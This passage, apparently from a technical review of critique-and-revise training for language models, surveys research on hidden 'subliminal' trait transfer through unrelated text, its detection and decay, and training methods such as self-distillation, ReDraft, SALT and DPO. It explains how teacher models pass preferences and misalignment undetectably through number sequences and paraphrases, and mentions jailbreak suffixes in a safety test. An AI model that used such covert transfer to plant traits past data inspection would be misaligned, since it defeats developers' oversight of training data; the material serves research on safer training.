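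Real editors don't choose positions at random. If an editor changes only the positions that show the trait, each edit removes it from one position, whereas some random edits are wasted on positions that were already fine. The table compares the two.

| Trait rate before training | Share of positions replaced | Rate after random edits | Rate after edits aimed at the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 72% | 70% |
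| 80% | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| 5% | 5% | 4.75% | 0% |
| 5% | 10% | 4.5% | 0% |

Targeting edits at the sentences that show a trait helps a great deal when the trait is rare, but little when nearly every sentence shows it. If a model gives a dishonest reason in one sentence out of twenty, an editor who finds every such sentence can remove the trait from the data while keeping 95% of the text. No realistic amount of untargeted rewriting would do as well.

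Assuming a single probability is a strong simplification. A real model conditions on context, so it can learn to stop praising forecasts while it still praises menus, and the kept praise for menus then wouldn't hold back the change on forecasts. The toy case therefore gives roughly the largest pull that kept text could exert. But a developer who wants to change a disposition is counting on some sharing between situations, because a correction made on café plans has to spread to poems and wiring. The more the model shares between situations, the more widely both the corrections and the kept text will affect its behavior.

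Targeting edits at a trait also requires an editor who can see it. If the trait affects word choice too faintly for any reader to notice, even careful edits are random with respect to it, and how much of the trait carries over into the trained model depends mainly on the share of text kept.

### Traits that no reader can find

Models can pass on traits through text that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it write number sequences, and trained a copy of the original model on the numbers. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, the copy then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Traits also passed through code and mathematical reasoning, and misaligned teachers made their students misaligned through number sequences even after the researchers had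 removed numbers with negative associations. The effect appeared when teacher and student started from the same model or closely matched ones.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem, which Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, summarise as follows: one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. Chen and colleagues' approximation shows why. A student that starts at $\Delta_S = 0$ takes its first average step in the direction $F\Delta_T$, and

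$$\Delta_T^{\top} F \Delta_T \ge 0$$

for any Fisher matrix. The subject of the text changes $F$, and so the size and exact direction of the step, but on average it cannot turn the student away from the teacher.

The step can still point in a poor direction because $F$ enlarges some components of the trait and shrinks others. Repeated training gradually corrects this. When the student learned from the teacher's full distribution at each position, Chen and colleagues recovered the hidden vector almost perfectly from a few hundred sequences. With sampled tokens, which supervised fine-tuning normally uses, recovery was much less accurate, even with tens of thousands of sequences. The correction that restores the shrunken components also magnifies the sampling error. Only more samples reduce that error, so further passes over the same ones don't help with it. New completions of old prompts helped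 as much as new prompts.

The drafter's hidden traits should transfer weakly through unedited text in a pipeline with a few hundred drafts, and more strongly in one with tens of thousands. If a developer trains the model on the drafter's full token probabilities so that it learns more from each draft, the model would also pick up those traits faster.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* proposes that the student learns a steering vector, the average shift that a trait instruction causes in the teacher's internal activity. When the experiments removed that shift while the teacher was writing its numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait. Adding the shift to a teacher without any instruction produced data that carried the trait. Across 16 animal preferences, students generally picked up the ones that adding such a vector could induce. An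 instruction whose effect is more complicated than adding a single vector, as a long passage of a constitution's might be, could therefore pass less to the student through unrelated text, though the paper did not test one.

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) attributed the signal to a few "divergence tokens" in the text, positions where teachers with different biases would predict different next tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), leaving those tokens out of training eliminated the effect. The gradient formula predicts something similar, since a position where teacher and student agree contributes nothing on average at the start of training. Schrodi and colleagues also found the effect fragile, since merely paraphrasing the prompts between the teacher's task and the student's training reduced it.

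### Faithful paraphrases

The paraphrase experiments in *You Didn't Have to Say it Like That* are closer to advice about cafés than number sequences are, because they use ordinary English and fix the meaning of every sentence in advance. GPT-4.1 nano, told to love a particular animal, wrote the paraphrases, and the training data included only those that a judge model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for fidelity. For sentences unrelated to animals, a further filter removed any paraphrase containing words associated with the animal. Another copy of GPT-4.1 nano then trained on 10,000 of the paraphrases. The table compares its preference for the animal with that of a copy trained on paraphrases from a model with no such instruction.

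| Animal the paraphraser loved | Sentences unrelated to animals | Sentences disparaging the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | not tested |

The disparaging sentences included claims that dolphins are vicious bullies. When a neutral model paraphrased them, the student's liking for dolphins barely changed (34.4%, compared with 31.8% for the untrained model), so frequent mention of dolphins does not explain the result. Softening of the insults apparently does not explain it either, since a second judge and a manual check found only seven softened or reversed sentences (0.3%) among the accepted dolphin paraphrases they examined.

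The strength of the effect varied widely, and no person rated how faithful the paraphrases were. The test with disparaging text covered only the two animals with the strongest results, but for those two, text that argued against a preference transmitted it about as well as neutral text did.

In a critique-and-revise pipeline, this result applies to the reviser at least as much as to the drafter. The paraphraser chose all the new words, and they carried its inclination. A reviser with a hidden leaning towards flattery might write frank answers, as instructed, and still pass on some of that leaning through its wording. The same mechanism could also help the developer. A model that rewrites a whole answer with a constitution in its prompt chooses every word under the constitution's influence, even those unrelated to values. This is possibly one reason why rewriting whole answers can change a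 trainee more than correcting single phrases does.

### Doubts about hidden transfer

Nief and colleagues argue that the whole effect is a by-product of one training method. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a model's weight matrices and trains small additions to them. Where $W_0$ is an original matrix,

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA,$$

and the rank $r$ limits how complicated the addition $BA$ can be. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, transfer was weak at very low ranks, strongest at a middle rank and weak again at high ones. A liking for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a liking for eagles at rank 64. A liking for dolphins, the strongest case in the paraphrase study, did not transfer at all. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, the effect disappeared for every animal.

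The effect also depended on the system prompt. With Qwen's default prompt in both training and testing, the student of a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers at rank 32, compared with 8.9% for the original model. When the system prompt was left empty in testing, the student's rate was only 12.9%. Nief and colleagues removed most of the effect by switching off the trained additions at a single word of the prompt, "Qwen". The student had evidently tied the preference to the context it was trained in.

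*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* also finds that students acquire such preferences only under low-rank training, but explains this differently, arguing that full fine-tuning makes the transfer too weak to see in behaviour. In its experiments, students trained on all their weights still learned the teacher's internal shift, though more weakly and less consistently. Both studies used small open models, and only one found the effect in Llama 3.1 8B. The strongest published results, including the paraphrases, came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose the service's training method, so nobody outside the company can say whether those results depend on LoRA.

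An independent reproduction found the effect again, but not consistently across models and traits. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the animal experiment and added actors, politicians and a task in which the teacher continues chess openings. Qwen2.5-7B showed a large effect, Gemma 3 4B a smaller one and Ministral 8B almost none. In one of the Qwen runs, about 78% of answers mentioned Donald Trump, compared with about 0.06% in the control. Chess moves generally transmitted traits less well than numbers did. For elephants, dogs and tigers, Qwen became less likely to name the animal after training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for it.

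Inspecting the data would not have revealed the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's number sequences from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.50 is chance. But they trained all of their students with LoRA at rank 8, so their reproduction does not resolve Nief and colleagues' objection.

Other work has widened the range of tasks. Egan and colleagues found transfer in seven new ones, again with Qwen2.5-7B. They also propose a way to find a hidden trait without knowing what it is. It requires fine-tuning copies of one model on several datasets by the same teacher. If $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change in the weights and $S$ measures how much the changes vary between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

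$$\hat{u} = \frac{S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar{\Delta} \rVert}.$$

The method favours changes that every dataset produces to the same degree over skills that only some datasets exercise. But in a pipeline meant to instil a value, that value should also appear consistently in every dataset, so the method cannot distinguish it from an unwanted trait.

### Fading over generations

Developers often use one model's outputs to train the next, so a trait in kept text could pass to later models too. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tracked a liking for owls through ten generations of students. Each student was a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned with low-rank adapters on number sequences generated by the previous model. The original teachers mentioned owls in every test answer, first-generation students in 55.6% of answers, and tenth-generation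 students in 21.1%. The untrained model never mentioned them in 300 attempts.

The rates of 55.6% and 21.1% describe favourable conditions, because they come from three chains, two of which Vo and colleagues chose because their teachers produced unusually many usable sequences. The filter passed only numbers, and it removed about 98% of the output from two of eight teachers trained in the same way from different random seeds. In another chain, the teacher mostly answered in words, so very little text passed and the trait died out.

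The tenth generation also shows how a test can miss a trait. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, none of the tenth-generation students' 180 answers mentioned an owl, yet their internal activity still leaned toward the original teachers'. Adding a tenth-generation student's internal shift to an untrained model made it mention owls in 18.9% of answers, again without the system prompt. Developers should test for a hidden trait in the same format as the training data, because a test in another format may miss it.

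Visible traits behave similarly. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026), models with traits such as sycophancy, misanthropy or a mystical tone answered questions about personal dilemmas, and fresh copies of the starting model were trained on the answers. Over repeated rounds, the traits mostly held steady or faded. With enough data, the mystical tone lasted at least 20 rounds without growing stronger. Amplification was rare and unstable. In one series, a superstitious optimism grew when the first model had been trained on 24 examples but fell almost to zero when it had been trained on 26.

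These experiments used unedited answers, so they match the toy case with $f = 0$, in which the trait does not change. Roe and colleagues did find reliable amplification when they kept training the same model to prefer its recent answers over the original model's. Their results suggest that under supervised fine-tuning, a trait in kept text is more likely to persist or fade than to grow.

### Choosing whose text will stay

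Applying these results to critique and revision requires inference, because none of the studies edited drafts to remove a value. Their teachers had preferences for animals or public figures, or openly displayed a persona, and every word in the students' training data came from the teacher. A revised draft mixes the drafter's words with a reviser's, which are written to counter the drafter's value. Vo and colleagues note that nobody knows whether hidden traits survive mixing. The paraphrase study also leaves doubt, because a reworded insult to dolphins is weak training against a student's preference, and reasoned objections to flattery might be much stronger training.

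The closest experiments on edited text, Dixit's agent records and *Phantom Transfer*, suggest caution because deleting harmful steps or paraphrasing the text left most of the unwanted influence in place. Neither shows that the remaining influence was subliminal, since a careful reader can also spot a bad plan in an agent's harmless steps.

If the inference is right, it is safest for the model being trained to write its own drafts, at temperature 1 and with no special instructions. The unedited text can then slow the change in values but cannot add a hidden trait. Training on preference pairs can offset some of the slowing, because part of the unedited text appears in both responses.

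Using a drafter from another model family changes the risk. Hidden traits have mostly failed to pass between families through number sequences, but Vo and colleagues cite work in which ordinary language transferred a trait between different architectures. Whether or not this happens, the trainee will learn whatever is visible in the kept text, such as a tendency to write long lists or a habit of ending with an offer of help.

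A developer who needs flattering drafts to correct should avoid instructing the trainee to flatter, even though this produces them quickly. Hidden transfer works best when the drafter and trainee share the same weights and the instruction shifts the drafter's word choice throughout the answer, and this method meets both conditions. The reviser removes only the praise it can recognise, so the instruction's other effects on the wording can remain in the fine-tuning target. Prompts that tend to elicit flattery without asking for it, such as a proud message from someone about to spend their savings, also produce drafts worth correcting, and the words that survive the edit are ones the trainee would have written without the instruction.

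A developer who has already used such an instruction can check how much of its influence remains in the kept text by comparing each token's probability under the drafter, with the instruction, to its probability under the trainee, without it. If the two are nearly always close, the trainee can learn little new from the kept text. Where they differ, the developer can leave the token out of the loss, as Schrodi and colleagues did, or have the trainee write that passage again without the instruction.

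## Deeper revision against a consistent style

A deep rewrite removes more of the trainee's habits, but the reviser writes more of the target and so brings in its own habits, such as its usual length and stock phrases. A light edit keeps most of the draft, including the trainee's voice.

Light edits can leave a visible seam. Suppose the trainee is a chatty assistant, and a user writes, "My dad is 84 and hit a parked car last week. He says he's fine to drive. Should I let it go?" The draft is, "Oh, that's a tough one! Honestly, everyone scrapes a car now and then, so I'd trust him. Maybe you could share the driving on longer trips? It might even be fun!" A more formal model then replaces only the bad advice:

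"Oh, that's a tough one! A collision with a stationary vehicle may indicate declining vision or cognition, and a professional driving assessment is advisable. Maybe you could share the driving on longer trips? It might even be fun!"

The middle sentence clearly comes from another writer. A model trained on many such answers will learn to switch register mid-answer too. The content is also inconsistent. The suggestion to share the driving made sense when the draft assumed that the father would keep driving, but now it partly contradicts the advice to have him assessed.

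### A tone for sensitive subjects

Rewriting the whole answer makes its style consistent, but can create a difference in style between answers in the dataset. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chatty answers, and a reviser that writes formally rewrites the 2,000 that concern safety, health or money. Tone now depends entirely on whether the subject is sensitive, so a model trained on these answers can fit them largely by recognising the subject and changing its tone.

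Such a model might answer a question about the history of the driving test very solemnly. If asked for a birthday toast that thanks Grandad for driving everyone home after the wine, it might write a charming one and ignore the wine. The request doesn't look like a safety question, so it doesn't trigger the serious tone or the judgement that came with it.

Constitutional AI's data was similarly split between revised answers to red-team prompts and unedited answers to ordinary requests. The same helpful model wrote both, so their basic voice was similar, but warnings and disapproval would have been much more common in the revisions.

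Tone is also easier to learn than judgement because it affects nearly every word. In a 200-token answer, for example, the reviser's phrasing might add an average of 0.5 to the loss at each token, or 100 in total. If the decision depends on a single token that the trainee gives a probability of 2%, it adds only −log 0.02, or 3.9. The trainee could then remove 96% of this extra loss by imitating the phrasing alone. Real decisions usually affect more than one word, but the imbalance can still be large.

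### Why familiar wording disturbs a model less

Training on text in another writer's style can also damage abilities unrelated to the training prompts. It changes the model's probabilities wherever its word choices differ from the writer's, even at words like "advisable" that have no bearing on the correction. Each change alters weights that the model may also use for arithmetic or code.

An early way to reduce this damage was to have the model being trained restate the training answers. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B Chat each question with its reference answer and asked it to write its own response, using the reference as a guide. For mathematics, they trained on the new response if its final answer matched the reference, and on the original answer otherwise.

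The table shows results from training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The helpfulness score is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to an older OpenAI model's. The safety score is how often the model responded safely to harmful requests followed by a jailbreak suffix, a string of text meant to defeat the model's refusals.

| Model | Helpfulness | Safety under jailbreak |
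|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 66.0% | 88.9% |
| Trained on the original answers | 27.6% | 52.7% |
| Trained on its own restatements | 65.1% | 86.2% |

Restating also did little harm to the skills the training was meant to teach. Models trained on restatements scored higher on function calls (36.6% against 34.8%) and slightly lower on code (18.3% against 18.9%). When Yang and colleagues mixed restated answers with the originals, the model's outputs changed less and it forgot less as the share of restatements grew. However, their safety test relied on keywords, so a model that had only learned to refuse in different words could have lost points.

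A newer method with the same abbreviation, SDFT, does without stored restatements. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model in two roles. The student sees only the question $x$ and writes an answer. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, also sees a demonstration $c$ of a good answer. Training brings the student's token probabilities closer to the teacher's at each position of the student's answer, which in theory means minimising

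$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big).$$

In practice, reversing the direction of the divergence worked better.

One experiment tested Qwen2.5-7B on choosing the right software tool. The model solved 42% of the examples unaided and all of them when it saw a suitable demonstration. With the demonstration in its prompt, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a copy fine-tuned directly on the demonstrations. A model can therefore give a good answer in something close to its own words. But because the experiment compared a prompted model with a trained one, it doesn't show how far training on the prompted answers would move the model.

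Shenfeld and colleagues also fine-tuned a student model on answers the teacher had written in advance, which resembles training on restatements. This worked better than ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but worse than their full method, which needs fresh answers during training and took about four times as long as SFT.

Their experiment with a reasoning model illustrates how copying a target's length can hurt accuracy. Olmo-3-7B-Think reasons at length before it answers, but the medical answers in the training set contained no reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning cut its average output from 4,612 to 3,273 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation kept the output at 4,180 tokens and raised accuracy to 43.7%. A reviser that always writes short answers could similarly harm a model that needs to reason through a problem.

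Staying close to the model's own distribution also has limits. Shenfeld and colleagues had difficulty when the new behaviour required a fundamental change in how a model generates text, such as starting to write out its reasoning. A developer who wants a model to start weighing other people's interests before it gives advice may need such a change.

### ReDraft: revising the failed attempt

Both kinds of self-distillation start from someone else's answer. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Redraft, Don't Just Distill*, start from the trainee's own failed attempt, as critique-and-revise training usually does. They taught the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images as well as text, to count objects, read analogue clocks and put four shuffled pieces of a photograph in order. Their procedure, ReDraft, has five steps:

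1. The model attempts the problem.
2. A verifier compares the final answer with the known solution and keeps correct attempts unchanged.
3. If the attempt is wrong, the model sees it again beside a reference answer by GPT-5.5, with instructions to correct the errors and preserve whatever is valid.
4. The verifier checks the revision and rejects it if the answer is still wrong.
5. The model trains on the accepted answers, with only the original problem in the prompt.

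If the model solves a share $Z$ of the problems at the first attempt and repairs a share $r$ of its failures, the share that supplies a training target is

$$S = Z + (1 - Z)\,r.$$

For the smaller model on clocks, $Z$ was 0.03% and $r$ was 56.84%, so $S$ was 56.85%. Keeping only correct first attempts would have left almost nothing to train on.

ReDraft taught the new tasks slightly better than imitating GPT-5.5's answers did, and it damaged earlier abilities far less. The table gives averages over both models and all three tasks, in percentage points.

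| Training method | Gain on the new task | Loss on earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating GPT-5.5's answers | 52.9 | 16.6 |
| Token-by-token self-distillation | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| ReDraft | 56.9 | 1.5 |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as 11.3 times less forgetting than imitation, but that figure depends heavily on one run, in which the larger model lost 62 points on earlier abilities after learning counting by imitation. Without that task and model, the average losses are 7.6 points for imitation and 1.6 for ReDraft, a ratio of about 4.6.

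Token-by-token self-distillation works much like Shenfeld and colleagues' method. It may have taught the model less because it trains on every difference between teacher and student, including differences in style. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which stylistic tokens contributed 6 to 15 times as much to the training signal as mathematical ones. That work limited the effect by capping each token's contribution, but Zhang and colleagues switched the cap off, so their comparison may understate what self-distillation can do.

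They also measured how familiar each kind of target was to the original model, using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. For the smaller model, median perplexity was 1.30 for its failed attempts, 1.62 for its revisions and 5.33 for GPT-5.5's answers. Over 200 tokens, these correspond to total losses of about 52, 96 and 335. The revisions and GPT-5.5's answers both reach the right solution, but the loss is only 44 higher than a failed attempt's for the revisions and 282 higher for GPT-5.5's answers. This calculation is rough, because it treats medians as averages and assumes equal lengths, but it suggests that training a model to imitate GPT-5.5 mostly teaches it how GPT-5.5 writes and reasons, and relatively little about the correction.

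Smaller weight changes do not fully explain why ReDraft caused less forgetting than imitation. It moved the weights by 0.56% of their original size on average, compared with 0.65% for imitation. The smaller model also learned something new from targets in familiar wording, as its accuracy on clocks rose from zero to 84.9%. This is encouraging for developers who worry that targets close to the trainee's own drafts will hold back a change in its values. But the result may not carry over to values, because the correct time is a short string that a program can check, whereas good advice has no single right wording.

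In one published example, a light edit left a false description in the fine-tuning target. The model first read a clock as 06:08:30 and described each hand as approximately halfway between two numbers. The revision corrected the time to 03:30:38 and changed which numbers each hand was between, but it still described all three hands as halfway, although the minute hand has barely passed the 6 at that time. The verifier accepted the revision because it checked only the final time. A verifier that checked only the main advice about the 84-year-old driver would likewise accept the leftover suggestion to share the driving.

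In the main experiments, the revision instruction included the correct answer. Without it, the 3-billion-parameter model repaired only 0.6% of its failures on clocks, while a 32-billion-parameter version repaired 99.5%. Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 edit the smaller model's attempts, changing only what needed correction. These edits had a median perplexity of 3.29, compared with 8.16 for GPT-5.5's own answers to the same tasks. The model trained on the edits reached 85.8% on clocks, compared with 76.4% after training on GPT-5.5's own answers, and forgot slightly less. A stronger reviser can therefore keep much of its style out of the targets by editing lightly.

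### How a critic's habits spread

A deep rewrite can teach a model an unwanted habit. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with text-to-image models in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*. In the method they examined, a critic model identifies what is wrong with an image and rewrites the user's prompt, without editing the image itself. The image model given the rewritten prompt acts as a teacher, and a student given only the user's original prompt learns to match it.

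In one example, the user asks for four brown monkeys and gets an image of three. The critic's rewrite restores the fourth but also puts the monkeys on a mossy log in golden sunset light. To test whether such additions spread, Li and colleagues told the critic to mention sunset light in every rewrite. It still agreed with the ordinary critic about 99% of the time on whether an image passed.

After training on these rewrites, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one of three image models tested, produced sunset light in 82.1% of test images, up from 2.2%. Its score for following the prompt went from 19.6 to 19.4, so it had learned the critic's lighting but, on average, none of its corrections. The ordinary critic had a milder effect because the scenery it added was varied. The share of images with plain backgrounds fell from 62.2% to 48.2%, and sunsets remained rare.

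A habit seems to spread because the critiques behind it are consistent. Li and colleagues also tried replacing half of the critiques with ones meant for other images, and with their own training method, the score fell only from 30.9 to 28.4. Mismatched critiques push the model in different directions, so their effects partly cancel, while a request for sunset light pushes it the same way every time.

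The obvious remedy is to make the critic write less. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without the sunset instruction.

| Critic's rewrite | Median length | Score for following the prompt | Plain backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | – | 19.6 | 62.2% |
| Whole scene in new words | 23 words | 21.4 | 48.2% |
| No details beyond the diagnosis | 15 words | 20.1 | 61.8% |
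| Emphasis words only | 10 words | 19.5 | 60.7% |

The smallest edits spread almost no scenery and taught the model almost nothing, for a reason specific to this method. The user's prompt already contained the word "four", so correcting the faulty detail left the prompt unchanged. With text drafts, though, the fault is in the draft itself. Replacing "I'd trust him" with "get him tested" changes the training target, so even a short edit can teach the model something.

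Li and colleagues' solution was to train on the difference between two versions of the critic's prompt that were identical except for the faulty detail, like minimal-contrast pairs in text. This raised the score to 30.2 with the critic biased toward sunsets, and only 2.4% of the images had sunset light.

In the basic method, the student trained only on prompts whose images had failed, yet the sunsets appeared in most test images. Perhaps nothing in those prompts distinguished them from others, so the student could not limit the sunsets to them. Sensitive subjects are easier to recognise, so a text model might use the reviser's tone only on those subjects, but it might also use it everywhere.

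### Restoring the voice after the revision

A developer can run a second pass that changes a revision's voice but not its decision. The developer gives a model the revision and a few of the trainee's ordinary answers, and tells it to adjust only the wording and length. For the driving question, the model might write, "Oh, that's a tough one! Honestly, hitting a parked car can mean his eyesight or reactions are slipping, so I'd get him a driving assessment before he drives again. Could you give him lifts until then?"

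A friendlier voice may soften the advice, for example to "an assessment might be worth thinking about at some point". To catch this, a judge can write down the recommendation in each version without seeing the other, and the developer can reject pairs whose recommendations differ. The choice of paraphrasing model matters even if every recommendation survives, because a model can pass on hidden preferences through faithful paraphrases. The argument for this pass is mostly theoretical, though GPT-5.5's light edits of clock readings suggest that an outside model can keep most of the trainee's wording.

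### Rewriting ordinary answers too

The same reviser can also rewrite answers on ordinary subjects, so that its style no longer identifies the sensitive ones. Suppose it rewrites 4,000 of the ordinary answers in the dataset with 2,000 sensitive and 8,000 ordinary answers. Only a third of the answers in its style are then about sensitive subjects, compared with all of them before. The style is still linked to sensitive subjects, because the reviser rewrote every sensitive answer but only half of the others, and the link disappears only when it has rewritten all the ordinary answers too.

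However, the trainee then takes on the reviser's style in all its answers, and the forgetting experiments suggest that this would disturb its other abilities more. This remedy therefore makes most sense when the reviser is the trainee itself or when the developer prefers the reviser's style anyway. The reviser must also be allowed to leave good advice unchanged. If it looks for harm in every answer, it may add warnings to harmless ones, such as a soup recipe.

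### Having the trainee restate the revision

Yang and colleagues' procedure is the best-tested way to remove a foreign style. Here, the revision serves as the reference answer, and the trainee restates it in its own words. Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that training on stored restatements brings only part of the benefit of self-distillation.

Restating also brings back the trainee's own habits. An assistant that tends to reassure people may turn "get him tested before he drives again" into "a quick check-up could give you both peace of mind". Yang and colleagues wanted to preserve their model's existing behaviour, including its refusals, but the same procedure may also preserve faults that the training is meant to correct.

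The developer therefore needs to compare each restatement with the revision. Suppose the old habit returns in 15% of restatements, and a judge catches four in five of those without rejecting any good ones. The judge removes 12% of all restatements and misses 3%, so the old habit appears in 3.4% of the 88% that remain.

When a restatement failed, Yang and colleagues used the original answer instead. In a pipeline for values, most failures would probably occur where the trainee's habit is strongest. With the same fallback, those targets would keep the reviser's voice while the rest sounded like the trainee, and tone would again mark the difficult subjects. Sampling restatements until one passes avoids this but takes more compute.

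Restatements can also refer to a text the user never saw. Shenfeld and colleagues found that their student model sometimes opened with phrases like "Based on the text..." because the teacher model had a text and wrote that way. They suppressed these openings by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss, without reducing accuracy. Doing the same in values training could weaken its effect, since Qi and colleagues found that safety training changes the first few tokens most, so it is safer to delete the phrases from the targets before training.

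## Training on the revision alone or on its contrast with the draft

Supervised fine-tuning on revisions doesn't use the drafts, although each draft shows what the trainee should stop writing. In the signature example, the draft begins "You can sign with her login" and the revision begins "You can't sign with her login". The developer can apply the ordinary loss to the whole revision, apply it only to the words the editor changed, add a penalty on the words the editor removed, or train the model to prefer the revision to the draft. The table shows each method's direct effect on each part of the two texts.

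| Training method | Added words | Removed words | Kept text before the first edit | Kept text after the first edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the whole revision | More probable | No effect | More probable | More probable |
| SFT on edited words only | More probable | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| SFT with a penalty on removed words | More probable | Less probable | More probable | More probable |
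| Preference training | More probable | Less probable | No effect | More probable in the revision, less probable in the draft |

The last two columns matter because kept text pulls the trainee back towards its old way of writing as training moves it away.

### Loss on the edited words only

To restrict the loss, let $m_t$ be 1 if the editor changed the token at position $t$ and 0 otherwise:

$$L_{\text{edit}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t} \sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

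In a 500-token target with 10 edited tokens, each edited token has a weight of 1/10 in this loss and 1/500 in an ordinary loss averaged over the whole target.

The difference can be large. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-32B to follow instructions about how it reasons, such as to reason in Chinese but answer in English. An editor found the first violation in the model's reasoning and replaced as little text as possible, usually one or two tokens. The model continued from the corrected text, and the editor stepped in again at the next violation. The researchers trained one copy on every token of the resulting texts and another on the corrections alone. They also trained a third copy on corrections alone, but kept collecting new mistakes from it during training. The table gives averages over three runs.

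| Test | Before training | Loss on every token | Loss on corrections | Corrections of new mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the trained kinds of instruction | 13% | 40.3% | 87% | 97% |
| Same, on unfamiliar prompts | 21% | 57.1% | 96.6% | 95% |
| Obeys new kinds of instruction | 2% | 5% | 68.4% | 34% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 61% | 61% | 57% | 59% |

The first two copies trained on the same texts, so data quality can't explain the gap between them. The copies trained on corrections also had a KL penalty, which kept their predictions on the text between corrections close to the original model's. The penalty should slow learning, so it probably doesn't explain the gap either. It has much the same effect as keeping some of the trainee's own text, but the developer can choose the penalty's strength.

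Reasoning in Chinese is easy to correct this way because a single Chinese token often leads the model to continue in Chinese. Replacing "wonderful" with "risky" in an answer about a café may not have the same effect on the rest of the answer. Letting the model continue from the correction would still be useful, because the later text would fit the new advice.

A mask can also miss deletions. *HyperEdit* (2025), which trains a model to edit a text it can see, adds a masked loss to the ordinary one and marks only inserted or replaced tokens. If the café reviser only deleted "What a wonderful plan!", this rule would mark nothing, and the trainee would learn nothing from a loss on marked tokens alone. Yakovleva and colleagues mark the first token that differs from the original text, so they would mark "The", which now stands where the draft had "What".

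### A penalty on removed words

Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, made use of removed words as well. Doctors and scribes had corrected machine-written clinical notes in the course of their work, changing about 6% of the tokens. The method, called SALT, aligns the two versions of a note and applies the ordinary loss to kept and added words. For a removed word to which the model gives probability $p$, the loss is instead

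$$L_{\text{removed}} = -\log(1 - p).$$

This lowers the word's score in proportion to $p$, so the penalty acts mainly on words the model was likely to write and fades as they become improbable. The paper's formula also applies the penalty to added words, but according to the text, training should make those words more probable, so anyone implementing SALT should follow the text.

SALT improved modestly on ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected notes. Word overlap with the editors' versions rose from 57.77 to 58.39, and agreement on medical concepts rose from 61.02 to 62.13. The model's use of words that editors had removed fell by about 5%. With the penalty alone, it fell by 17%, but the model's use of words that editors had added also fell, by 18%, so a model can learn from a penalty what to avoid without learning what to write instead.

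SALT has two drawbacks for changing values. First, it trains on the kept words in both the draft and the revision, so "The location is good" also becomes more probable after "What a wonderful plan!". A developer can avoid this by setting the weight on the draft's kept words to zero. Second, SALT treats every removed word as a mistake, so it suits light edits better than heavy ones. When Yao and colleagues used independently written summaries as if they were edits, about 46% of the tokens counted as changed, and they had to reduce this to 19% to keep training stable. If the café answer were completely rewritten, SALT would penalise almost every word of the draft, including harmless ones.

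### Preferring the revision to the draft

Preference training compares whole responses. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from a frozen copy of the model, $p_{\text{ref}}$, and measures how far training has changed the probability of a response:

$$r_\theta(y) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\beta$ is a constant that the developer chooses. For a revision $y$ and a draft $d$, the loss is

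$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(y) - r_\theta(d)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}.$$

The loss falls when the revision gains more probability than the draft, relative to where each started.

Suppose both responses begin with the same words $a$, followed by $y'$ in the revision and $d'$ in the draft. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so

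$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_\theta(d \mid x) = \big[\log p_\theta(a \mid x) + \log p_\theta(y' \mid x, a)\big] - \big[\log p_\theta(a \mid x) + \log p_\theta(d' \mid x, a)\big].$$

The two terms for $a$ are identical, so they cancel whatever the model's weights are, and the same is true for $p_{\text{ref}}$. The shared opening therefore contributes nothing to the gradient. If a light edit keeps "Oh, that's a tough one!" at the start of the driving answer, DPO neither reinforces nor discourages the phrase.

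*Marco-o1 v2* (2025) masks the opening shared by the chosen and rejected responses in DPO, to focus training on what follows. With the standard DPO loss, this mask does not change the gradient.

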